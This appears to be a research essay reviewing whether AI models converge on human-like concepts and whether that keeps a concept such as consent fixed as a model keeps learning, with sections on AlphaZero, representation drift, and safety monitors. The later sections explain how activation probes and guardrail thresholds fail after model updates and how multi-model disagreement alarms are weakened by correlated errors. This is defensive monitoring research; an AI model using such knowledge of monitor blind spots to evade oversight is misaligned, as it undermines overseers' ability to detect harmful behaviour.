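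Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, added human judgements to the comparison. They ran 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of everyday objects and summarised each model's table of similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension records how strongly each photograph shows some property. They scored how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models, using shuffled photographs to correct for chance.

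People could usually tell what a widely shared dimension was about by looking at its top photographs. They found no common theme in 4% of the most shared dimensions, compared with 78% of the least shared. About 80% of the most shared dimensions grouped photographs by the kind of thing they showed, sometimes along with how it looked.

The human judgements came from a task in which people saw three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out. Models with more universal dimensions predicted these choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. They also better predicted activity in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain involved in recognising objects. Mahner and colleagues then split each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a less universal one. The more universal half predicted 42% of the human choices and the other half predicted 37%, while guessing would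 get 33% right.

The shared dimensions are the more human ones, but they still predict people's choices poorly. Some errors are unavoidable because people do not always choose alike. The less universal dimensions also contributed as much as the more universal ones to each model's table of similarities, so much of how a model sorts objects is neither shared with other models nor easy for people to interpret.

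### Do larger models become more human-like?

In vision, size alone seems to make little difference. Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation between how universal a model's dimensions were and its number of parameters (0.08) or its accuracy at classifying photographs (−0.04). This seems to conflict with the rise in mKNN that Huh and colleagues reported, although the two measures are very different. In earlier comparisons of models with brains and human judgements, including work by Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues, training data and objectives had often mattered more than size or architecture.

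Developers can also train models directly to match human similarity judgements. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) reports that models trained this way also perform better on unfamiliar kinds of data. When Mahner and colleagues examined nine models that had received such further training, eight had more universal dimensions than before. Such training is useful for building human-like systems, but its success is weak evidence that networks would arrive at human concepts by themselves. It also requires people who can make the judgements reliably, which becomes harder as a system learns distinctions people have never drawn.

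*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compare language models with brain scans. In most of the studies, researchers fitted a linear map from a model's activations to the brain activity of people who read or heard the same text, then measured how well the map predicted new recordings. Several groups found that predictions were more accurate for larger models, and in one study accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size.

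Two other studies in the review complicate this. Lin and colleagues pointed out that larger models have longer vectors, which give the linear map more numbers to work with. When they compared trained models with untrained ones whose vectors had the same length, the advantage of size shrank or reversed. A similar problem inflated CKA scores for wide networks. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Further gains in predicting text did not improve the match.

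The evidence for a closer match in larger and more capable models seems mixed, since the trend may depend on whether researchers control for vector length. López-Cardona and colleagues, however, conclude that the evidence generally supports it. The levelling-off is also hard to interpret, because the models may have stopped becoming more human-like, or they may already capture everything a brain scanner can detect.

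In a study of moral judgement included in the review, Meek and colleagues fine-tuned language models on either examples of moral reasoning or brain recordings. Neither method consistently improved the models' match with brain activity or their performance on the moral task.

### What happened when a chess program surpassed people?

All these comparisons involve models that learned from human data. But AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. Studying it is a rare chance to see what happens to human concepts when a system passes human ability.

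In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Some were simple, such as whether a king is in check. Others came from the scoring rules of Stockfish, a conventional chess program that includes many standard human ideas about the game. For each concept, they fitted a linear read-out to predict it from AlphaZero's activations on about 100,000 chess positions, then tested the read-out on other positions. They repeated this for every layer and at many points during training.

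Researchers could recover many human concepts, at least in part, from AlphaZero's internal representations. Often a concept was barely detectable until about 32,000 training steps, then quickly became easier to detect. AlphaZero cannot have copied these concepts from human players, so playing the same game was enough to produce something similar.

For some concepts, however, the match later weakened. The read-out predicted Stockfish's score for threats against a player's pieces increasingly well as AlphaZero improved, then less well as AlphaZero became stronger still. Stockfish's material score, which values the pieces on the board, also became harder to recover from the later layers after about 100,000 of the million training steps. AlphaZero may have refined these concepts, or kept the same information in a form that a linear read-out cannot detect. Either way, such a read-out would have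 become less reliable for monitoring AlphaZero as the program got better.

#### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and human players lacked.

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of chess strength, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the other.
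2. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and some worse alternatives. They then looked for a direction *v* in its activation space along which the preferred line scored at least as high at every step. If *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations at step *t* of the better and worse lines, the problem is to

   minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to ⟨*v*, *z*ₜ⁺⟩ ≥ ⟨*v*, *z*ₜ⁻⟩ for every *t*

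Here ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*. Keeping this sum small makes most of the numbers zero, which gives a simpler direction. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.
3. They tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right moves in such positions, could learn the concept from examples and apply it to new positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
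4. They kept a concept only if directions taken from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than directions taken from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

One of the surviving concepts involves a bishop move. A grandmaster placed the bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen and gain an advantage. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they would not normally have combined the two in this position.

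Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or explanations for the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
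| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual calculation over the 13 concepts gives at least 0.3 for this spread of gains and losses. The improvement is probably real but much less certain than reported.

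It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves rather than taught them the concepts. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped to separate these explanations. The researchers used such a control for the earlier versions of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

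The experiment gives some support to the optimistic view that a system that surpasses people adds new concepts to a shared stock, and that people can learn some of them. But Schut and colleagues selected concepts that were easy to teach, and the human students were among the best players in the world. The AI students were earlier versions of AlphaZero, so the study does not show whether a separately trained program would find the same concepts.

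AlphaZero also gave less weight to a familiar concept, the value of the pieces, than people do. A medical AI could likewise keep the concept of informed consent but give it less weight than a finer distinction its users had never noticed. People can check such a change in chess by seeing who wins, but they have no comparable test for informed consent.

### Do models converge on reality or on the human view of it?

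AlphaZero made its own data, but most current models learn from records that people made. This has led to a broader objection to the Platonic hypothesis, which is that models may be converging on the human-scale world as people observe it rather than on reality itself.

The objection starts with the source of the data. Cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see, and people point them at things they find interesting. Most text describes the same things in human categories. Adding satellite images and medical scans would give models a wider view, but people also design the instruments that produce them and choose what to measure.

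Even unlimited data might not lead to a single set of concepts, because physicists use different theories at different scales, and one theory does not always turn smoothly into another. For example, wave optics should turn into ray optics, which treats light as straight lines, as the wavelength approaches zero. But where many rays bunch together, as in the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool, ray optics predicts infinite brightness. Real light forms fine fringes there, and the philosopher Robert Batterman argues that explaining them takes ideas from both theories. Concepts that a system learned at one scale might therefore fail at another.

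An observer's choices can also matter at a single scale. The entropy of a gas is roughly the number of molecular arrangements that look the same from outside. It depends on how finely someone divides up the molecules' possible positions and speeds, and the laws governing the molecules do not determine that division. If even a gas has no uniquely natural description, a system with different instruments and interests might settle on different concepts from ours.

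#### How strong is the objection?

Human culture cannot explain all the agreement. The dimensions that vision models share predicted brain activity in macaques, which do not write or take photographs, better than the dimensions the models do not share. AlphaZero learned recognisable chess concepts without training on human games. But macaques are primates that live among objects of the same size as those around us, and AlphaZero played a game that people invented. Neither case shows that a system working at a very different scale, or on a very different task, would form similar concepts.

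The argument from physics is a bigger problem for the Platonic hypothesis than for alignment. An AI can use one theory for molecules and another for hospitals, as people do, and it would still need something like the concept of a patient to predict what happens on a ward. Some descriptions of a gas are also better than others, because few quantities predict its later behaviour as well as temperature does.

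Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem already allows for some dependence on the observer, because it applies only to agents that make the same predictions about the same observations. Still, if the objection is right, nothing about reality guarantees that future systems will share our concepts.

#### The convergent-realist view

Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successive scientific theories come closer to the truth. Defenders such as Richard Boyd argue that the success of science would otherwise be hard to explain. Larry Laudan replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) that many successful theories relied on things that do not exist, such as caloric, a fluid that scientists once thought carried heat.

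Convergent realism doesn't guarantee that models will keep human concepts, because models that approach the truth will agree with people only where people are already right. The modern theory of heat, for example, kept temperature but discarded caloric. Similarly, a system that understood human decisions far better than we do might keep the concept of informed consent, or replace it with several more precise concepts that don't correspond to it. On the observer-relative view, human concepts will last as long as the data and tasks remain human, but on the realist view they could disappear even then, because the system had come to understand the world better.

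Huh and colleagues acknowledge a more ordinary reason for human-like representations, which is that researchers tend to aim for human-like performance. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of models is biased towards tasks people find useful. Some of the agreement between models and people may therefore come from human choices about which models to build. That influence would weaken if developers cared only about results, as DeepMind did when it trained AlphaZero to win.

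### Does agreement today predict agreement later?

Current agreement is reasonable evidence about somewhat more capable systems if they learn from similar data and work on problems that people can judge. It is much weaker evidence about systems that learn mainly from their own experience, of which AlphaZero is the clearest example so far.

Researchers could not have predicted from its early training which human concepts would become harder to read. While the match with Stockfish's threat score was still rising, for example, they would have had no reason to expect it to fall later.

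## Does convergence between models keep a concept fixed while one model goes on learning?

Nearly all the evidence for convergence comes from comparing finished networks, but the anchoring claim is about a single network that keeps changing. Suppose ten hospitals each install an assistant from a different developer, and all ten assistants represent consent in the same way on the first day. Their agreement is evidence of what the ten training runs had in common, but it doesn't show whether any one assistant will still represent consent that way after a year of learning from the forms it processes.

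Comparing the ten assistants with one another again after a year could miss a change they all shared. If hospital forms are much the same everywhere, all ten might come to treat a ticked box as consent. They would still agree with one another and their similarity scores would still be high, but they would all release records that they once withheld. Someone would have to compare each assistant with its own earlier version to notice the change.

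### What would pull a model back?

For convergence to hold a concept in place, the shared representation would have to be an attractor. This is a state that a system returns to after something pushes it away, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. A toy model with one number shows what this requires. Let *x*ₜ be the position of a concept after *t* updates, and let *d* be the position that best fits the data the network is learning from now. Each update closes a fraction *r* of the gap:

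*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *r*(*d* − *x*ₜ)

Suppose the shared concept is at 0, *r* is 0.1, and narrow training has pushed the network's concept to 10. If the network goes back to broad data that favour 0, its concept returns to about 1.2 after 20 updates. If it instead learns from hospital forms that favour 10, its concept stays at 10, and a network whose concept started at 0 moves to about 8.8 after 20 updates on the same forms. If the data have no bearing on the concept, *r* is zero and nothing brings the concept back, while updates made for other reasons can push it further away.

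Whether a concept is an attractor therefore depends on what a network is currently learning from. Broad human text might lead every network to the same concept of consent, but that concept could stop being an attractor for a network that began learning mainly from consent forms.

Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model on narrow data until its concept of consent moved, then resuming broad training to see whether the concept moved back. To test the anchoring claim, they would also have to repeat the experiment, replacing the broad training with the data that a deployed system encounters.

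#### Models that moved apart and came back

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, did not run that test, but they found that models' predictions diverged and then became more similar. For each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, they compared five models with different random seeds over the course of their original training, measuring the KL divergence between their next-token predictions.

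| Training steps | What the models were learning | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Very little; all tokens were about equally likely | Hardly changed |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Fell sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | How to use the preceding text | Rose sharply |
| After 2,000 | How to use the preceding text better | Fell slowly, except in the smallest models |

The slow fall in the last row is some evidence for an attractor, and the fall was faster in larger models. But all these models were still learning from broad text, which is the favourable case in the toy model. Another limitation is that the study measured predictions, and models with similar predictions can have different representations.

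Each model's predictions kept improving even while the models moved apart, so improving at the same task does not always make models more alike. The models later converged again, but unevenly. They came to agree well on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the", but on rare words they finished further apart than they had started. This fits the weaker agreement on rare words that Bangachev and colleagues found, although the largest model here was very small by present standards.

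#### A model that moved away

Huh and colleagues reported a case in which further training reduced convergence. Their CLIP models, which learn by matching images with captions, were more similar to language models than their other vision models were. Fine-tuning the CLIP models to classify ImageNet photographs lowered this similarity.

The fall shows that a network close to the shared representation can move away from it when its new task is narrower than its old one. A hospital assistant that works mostly on forms is in much the same position. But CLIP got some of its similarity to that representation from the captions, so the fall does not show that a network would lose similarity it had reached without them.

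### How far do representations drift?

Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, measured the movement in a language model with 125 billion parameters, not counting a large built-in memory table. The model learned seven tasks in sequence. Each was to produce the correct form of a word in another language, such as Navajo, Armenian or Amharic. After every task, Wu gave the model the same mathematics and programming problems, none of which came from the seven tasks, and recorded its final-layer representations. If *h* is a problem's representation before the seven tasks and *h*′ is its representation afterwards, the drift is

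drift = √(Σ‖*h*′ − *h*‖² / Σ‖*h*‖²)

with the sums taken over all the problems. A drift of 100% means that the representations typically moved by as much as their own length.

Wu compared three places to store what the model learned: the memory table, which the model consults for short sequences of tokens; a single LoRA correction that kept changing with each task; and a fresh LoRA correction for each task, which Wu merged into the model's weights before the next task.

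| Where the new learning went | Mathematics, after one task | Mathematics, after seven | Programming, after seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table | 25% | 26% | 15% |
| Fresh correction for each task | 45% | 64% | 35% |
| One correction throughout | 46% | 97% | 39% |

Learning to inflect words in seven languages greatly changed the model's representations of mathematics problems, though the tasks were unrelated to mathematics. Large drift did not necessarily do damage, since the version that drifted by 97% became slightly better at predicting the reference solutions.

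Successive updates also partly undid one another. If they had all been at right angles, the square of the final drift would have equalled the sum of the squared changes from each task. For mathematics, it was 15% of that sum with the memory table, and 41% and 56% with the LoRA methods. The memory-table version had drifted by 25% after one task and was still about that far from its starting point after seven. It kept moving but did not return, so the partial cancellation doesn't show that an attractor was pulling it back.

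The average over general problems also did not show what happened to newer knowledge. With the memory table, representations of words from the earlier language tasks drifted by 26 to 62% after the model trained on later ones. How much a model forgot about a task tracked the drift on that task's own inputs (rank correlation 0.85), not the drift on mathematics and programming. A developer who wants to know whether a model's concept of consent has drifted should therefore test it on cases about consent, not on a general benchmark. All these figures come from one training run per method, and none of the tasks involved values.

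#### Stable behaviour with moving representations

In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained smaller networks to classify images in 20 successive tasks, each with five new classes of photograph. The most successful method, called replay, also trained the network on stored examples from earlier tasks. With replay, the network continued to classify the first task's photographs well, although its representations of them changed steadily.

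The arrangement of the photographs changed much less than the individual vectors. CKA between the representations after the first task and after the last was between about 0.68 and 0.80 in all but the earliest stage of the network. In a separate experiment with recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, accuracy on old tasks nearly always stayed above 95%, but the correlation between a network's activity patterns fell to 0.59 over the longest interval.

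The relations between items survived a lot of other learning, which seems to support the anchoring claim. But the networks were also practising on old examples, and without this replay they quickly forgot their earlier tasks. Wu's model had no such practice, and with the LoRA methods its CKA for the mathematics problems fell to 0.37 and 0.13. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but practice on old examples is a more likely reason for the stability than a pull towards a universal representation.

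### How can a concept drift when similarity is perfect?

Even perfectly preserving the arrangement of cases would not be enough to keep the concept fixed. Suppose a model places ten cases on a line, at positions 1 to 10, from most harmless to most harmful, and a fixed read-out classifies anything above 5.5 as harmful. If further learning then shifts every case by 2 in the same direction, two of the cases are classified differently, even though the distances between cases are unchanged.

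| Case | Position before | Judgement before | Position after | Judgement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Harmless | 3 | Harmless |
| 2 | 2 | Harmless | 4 | Harmless |
| 3 | 3 | Harmless | 5 | Harmless |
| 4 | 4 | Harmless | 6 | **Harmful** |
| 5 | 5 | Harmless | 7 | **Harmful** |
| 6 | 6 | Harmful | 8 | Harmful |
| 7 | 7 | Harmful | 9 | Harmful |
| 8 | 8 | Harmful | 10 | Harmful |
| 9 | 9 | Harmful | 11 | Harmful |
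| 10 | 10 | Harmful | 12 | Harmful |

Cases 4 and 5 have changed sides, but neither similarity score detects it. The distances between cases are unchanged, so each case has the same neighbours and an mKNN score based on distance is 1. CKA is also 1, because it subtracts the averages before comparing the tables.

A shift of 2 in the other direction would be more dangerous, because the read-out would misclassify cases 6 and 7 as harmless. If learning reversed the line, so that case 1 moved to 10 and case 10 moved to 1, both scores would still be 1, but the read-out would misclassify all ten cases.

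The same reasoning applies to vectors. Suppose a linear read-out has fixed weights *w* and a fixed threshold. If learning moves a representation *h* by *e*, the score changes by exactly

*w* · (*h* + *e*) − *w* · *h* = *w* · *e*

Even a large movement at right angles to *w* has no effect, while a small movement along *w* can reverse a judgement. Wu derives the same relation for a language model's choice between two words, where *w* is the difference between the words' output vectors. Neither mKNN nor CKA includes *w*, so neither can show whether a movement has an effect.

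A fixed read-out works only if the model's coordinate system stays fixed, and convergence does not ensure that. Murphy and Brostow had to fit a rotation to transfer directions between models that arrange words similarly. A rotation may also be necessary between two versions of one model, if an update changes the coordinates but not the arrangement.

The model's own later layers can adjust as its representations move, because training changes both together. They tend to adjust where the training data reward correct answers, as replay did. If the data never include a case where someone ticked a box without understanding it, nothing in training corrects the model's judgement of that case.

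#### Monitors that go out of date

Developers already face this problem with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations to detect dangerous requests or private information. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that probes fitted to one version of a model can perform worse on the next. Retraining the probes on the updated model's activations recovered most of the lost performance. The updated model could usually still make the distinction, but along a different direction.

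Fine-tuning aimed at privacy damaged probes for private information more than other types of fine-tuning did. A hospital that trained its assistant to be more careful with records could therefore weaken its own privacy monitor.

A fixed probe's threshold can fail after a model is updated, even when its direction still works. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compares how fixed probes respond to the same prompts before and after an update. For the same amount of further training, fine-tuning for safety changed the probes' detection and false-alarm rates more than general fine-tuning did. Some updates were fairly harmless. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B became a chat model, the false-alarm rate stayed within the study's twofold limit.

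AUROC, a common test of probes, would not detect this failure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In the ten-case example, the shift does not change the order of the cases, so the AUROC stays at 1 even though the fixed threshold now gets two cases wrong.

Reinforcement learning can cause the same problem as fine-tuning. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) notes that one method widely used to improve reasoning changes all of a model's weights, with no guarantee that a direction found earlier will stay where it was.

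Retraining a probe is a practical solution, but it requires human-labelled examples. Those labels, not convergence, then keep the meaning of "harmful" fixed.

### What happens when the data come from another time?

Researchers can use models trained on old texts to study larger changes in data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented a 13-billion-parameter language model trained only on English text published before 1931. If capable models converge on the same moral concepts regardless of their training data, this model's judgments of people should be similar to those of present-day models.

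*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that convergence does not keep a concept fixed while one model goes on learning. In the study, 240 people talked to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predicted its moral judgements on items such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household. Before and after the conversation, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among people who used talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5.

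Talkie's answers evidently made the past seem less moral to participants, which would be surprising if the answers had matched modern ones. But this result measures what participants thought, not how far the models' judgements differed. The researchers selected 12 questions from about 420 candidates and chose one answer per model to each question in advance. GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in ability and style as well as in the age of its training text.

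talkie's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, also offers a modern model with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation, which makes a better comparison possible. Researchers could compare how the two models represent "dog", "honest" and "improper" to see whether moral concepts depend more on the period than concrete ones do. The versions without chat training would be best for this, because talkie's makers used a language model as a judge when training it to converse, and that judge could have introduced modern views. A search in October 2026 found no published comparison of this kind.

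Models in other languages also reproduce the outlook of their sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained models on Polish text from before 1918 and prompted two of them with a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia. The smaller one continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. The larger one imitated a demographic analysis and made up contradictory figures. This was a single prompt that invited such text, so it cannot show how often the models would express these views unprompted. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a model of classical Chinese reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

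These models were trained from scratch, so they show where different data lead but not how one model moves from one outcome to another. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, 2025) examined modern models given further training on period text. Their writing could fool an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from authentic historical prose, so some of the original training evidently survived. The reason may be inertia, meaning that a model changes slowly because it has already learned a great deal. Inertia only delays drift, whereas an attractor would reverse it, so a model that keeps learning for years could still drift.

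If all developers trained on text from 1930, their models might agree closely with one another. Models trained on text from 2026 might also agree closely with one another, but judge married women's work differently from the 1930 models. Convergence at each date is therefore compatible with a large change between them. Under Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, the later models might be able to recover the earlier concept, but the theorem does not imply that they would use it.

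Keeping a concept fixed is not always desirable either. In *ProgressGym*, Yang (2024) warns that a system could hold on to the moral blind spots of its own time. The project used 18 language models and nine centuries of text to test whether algorithms can track changes in human values and predict future ones. A method that prevented every change in a model's values would, if applied in 1930, have preserved the values of that time, including its moral blind spots.

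### Could developers use convergence on purpose?

Developers could use similarities between models, or between versions of one model, to detect or limit changes in a concept, instead of relying on convergence to happen by itself.

#### Carrying a concept into the next version

Developers can run the old and new versions of the model on the same ordinary texts, fit a rotation between their representations, and use it to transfer the old version's direction for consent to the new one. They can then examine the cases that the transferred direction classifies differently from the new version's own answers.

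Another option is to describe each input by its distances from a fixed set of examples, called anchors. In the ten-case example, cases 1 and 10 could be the anchors, and the read-out could classify a case as harmful if it is closer to case 10. This gives the original judgements, even after every case shifts by 2 or the line is reversed, because the anchors move with the other cases.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes of this kind on two Qwen2.5 models, with 315 prompts as anchors. The method measures the angles between an input's vector and the anchors' vectors. The changes to the models included fine-tuning them to refuse unsafe requests and storing their weights less precisely. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports that anchored probes reduced the change in AUROC after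 such updates. But AUROC does not show whether a fixed threshold still works. Rotating all the vectors together leaves the angles the same, but shifting them all generally changes the angles, so this version would not fully solve the ten-case problem.

Anchors help only if their own meaning stays the same. Suppose learning moves only case 10, to position 4. Cases 3, 4 and 5 are then closer to case 10 than to case 1, so the read-out labels them harmful although they have not moved. Similarly, if developers fit a flexible map on texts about consent, it may hide a real change in the concept by correcting for it as if only the coordinates had changed. Developers have to choose texts whose meaning they are confident has not changed, and they cannot rely on the model to choose them.

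#### Penalising change

Developers could also make it costly for a concept to move. Si and Qin tried this by adding a penalty to replay:

total loss = replay loss + *λ* × average squared movement of the first task's representations

They scaled the movement by the length of the original representations, and *λ* set the strength of the penalty. Larger values of *λ* reduced drift but made the networks worse at learning new tasks. Accuracy on the first task was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty did not visibly improve memory. A more selective penalty might interfere less with learning.

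Choosing what to penalise is hard. A penalty on all movement also blocks harmless rotations that the later layers could easily adjust to. A penalty on changes in the distances between items permits those rotations, but also the shift in the ten-case example. Penalising only movement along a particular read-out's weights would protect that read-out while restricting learning the least. Developers would then need to know in advance which read-outs and cases matter, and a model could still make mistakes on cases they left out.

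Another option is to store new learning where it cannot affect old concepts. In Wu's memory-table method, an input's representation stays exactly the same if no later task changes any table entry the input uses. The seven tasks together changed only 0.21% of the table. But the model learned difficult tasks less well this way, and tasks that shared entries interfered with one another.

Both methods stabilize a model by relying on its own earlier state. Si and Qin used the network's earlier representations as their reference, and Wu froze most of the weights. Either could work even if no two models had converged. Using other developers' models as the reference would depend on convergence, but it would also pass on any mistake those models share. And a penalty on changes to representations does not stop the model from using them differently, which seems to be what happens in emergent misalignment.

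#### Disagreement as an alarm

A hospital could detect drift, rather than prevent it, by asking several models about each difficult case and calling a person when the models' answers differ. If capable models normally share a concept of consent, a model whose concept has drifted should stand out.

This alarm is more useful when the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses 10% of harmful cases. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same case only 0.1% of the time, and the models disagree on every other case that any of them misses. Now suppose all three miss the same 5% of harmful cases because they learned from similar text, and their other mistakes are independent. Each model still misses 10%, but all three now miss the same case about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often. Adding a fourth model trained on the same text would hardly help.

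*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so agreement on correct answers cannot inflate the result. If two models picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and for more accurate models. The paper acknowledges that some wrong answers may be more tempting than others, so shared data may not explain all of this agreement, but the cause makes no difference for an alarm.

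If more accurate models also converge in their mistakes, an alarm based on disagreement between models becomes less useful as convergence increases. The anchoring claim depends on the models being alike, so the similarity that would support it would also weaken the alarm.

Forecasting provides another example, though a less convincing one than it first appears. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about whether an event would happen. The correlations between models were 0.74 to 0.82, and the paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters choose their probabilities independently of each other and of the events, with a variance of 0.05. Their errors would still have a correlation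 of

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05) ≈ 0.83

where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes. High correlations can therefore arise without any shared flaw in the forecasters. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

Disagreement between models can also set off an alarm for trivial reasons. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in which multiple-choice questions 24 models got wrong. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for particular answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions. A hospital that asked models to choose between "A: release" and "B: withhold" might therefore see disagreement that has nothing to do with consent. It should at least ask again with the options reversed.

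Models that learn from the same forms can also drift together without disagreeing more. Including a frozen copy of the original assistant would help, because it cannot drift. It would still require informed agreement after the other models had begun to treat a ticked box as enough. But it would also disagree with the newer models if the law on consent had changed and they had learned the new rule correctly, so a person would still have to decide which version was right.
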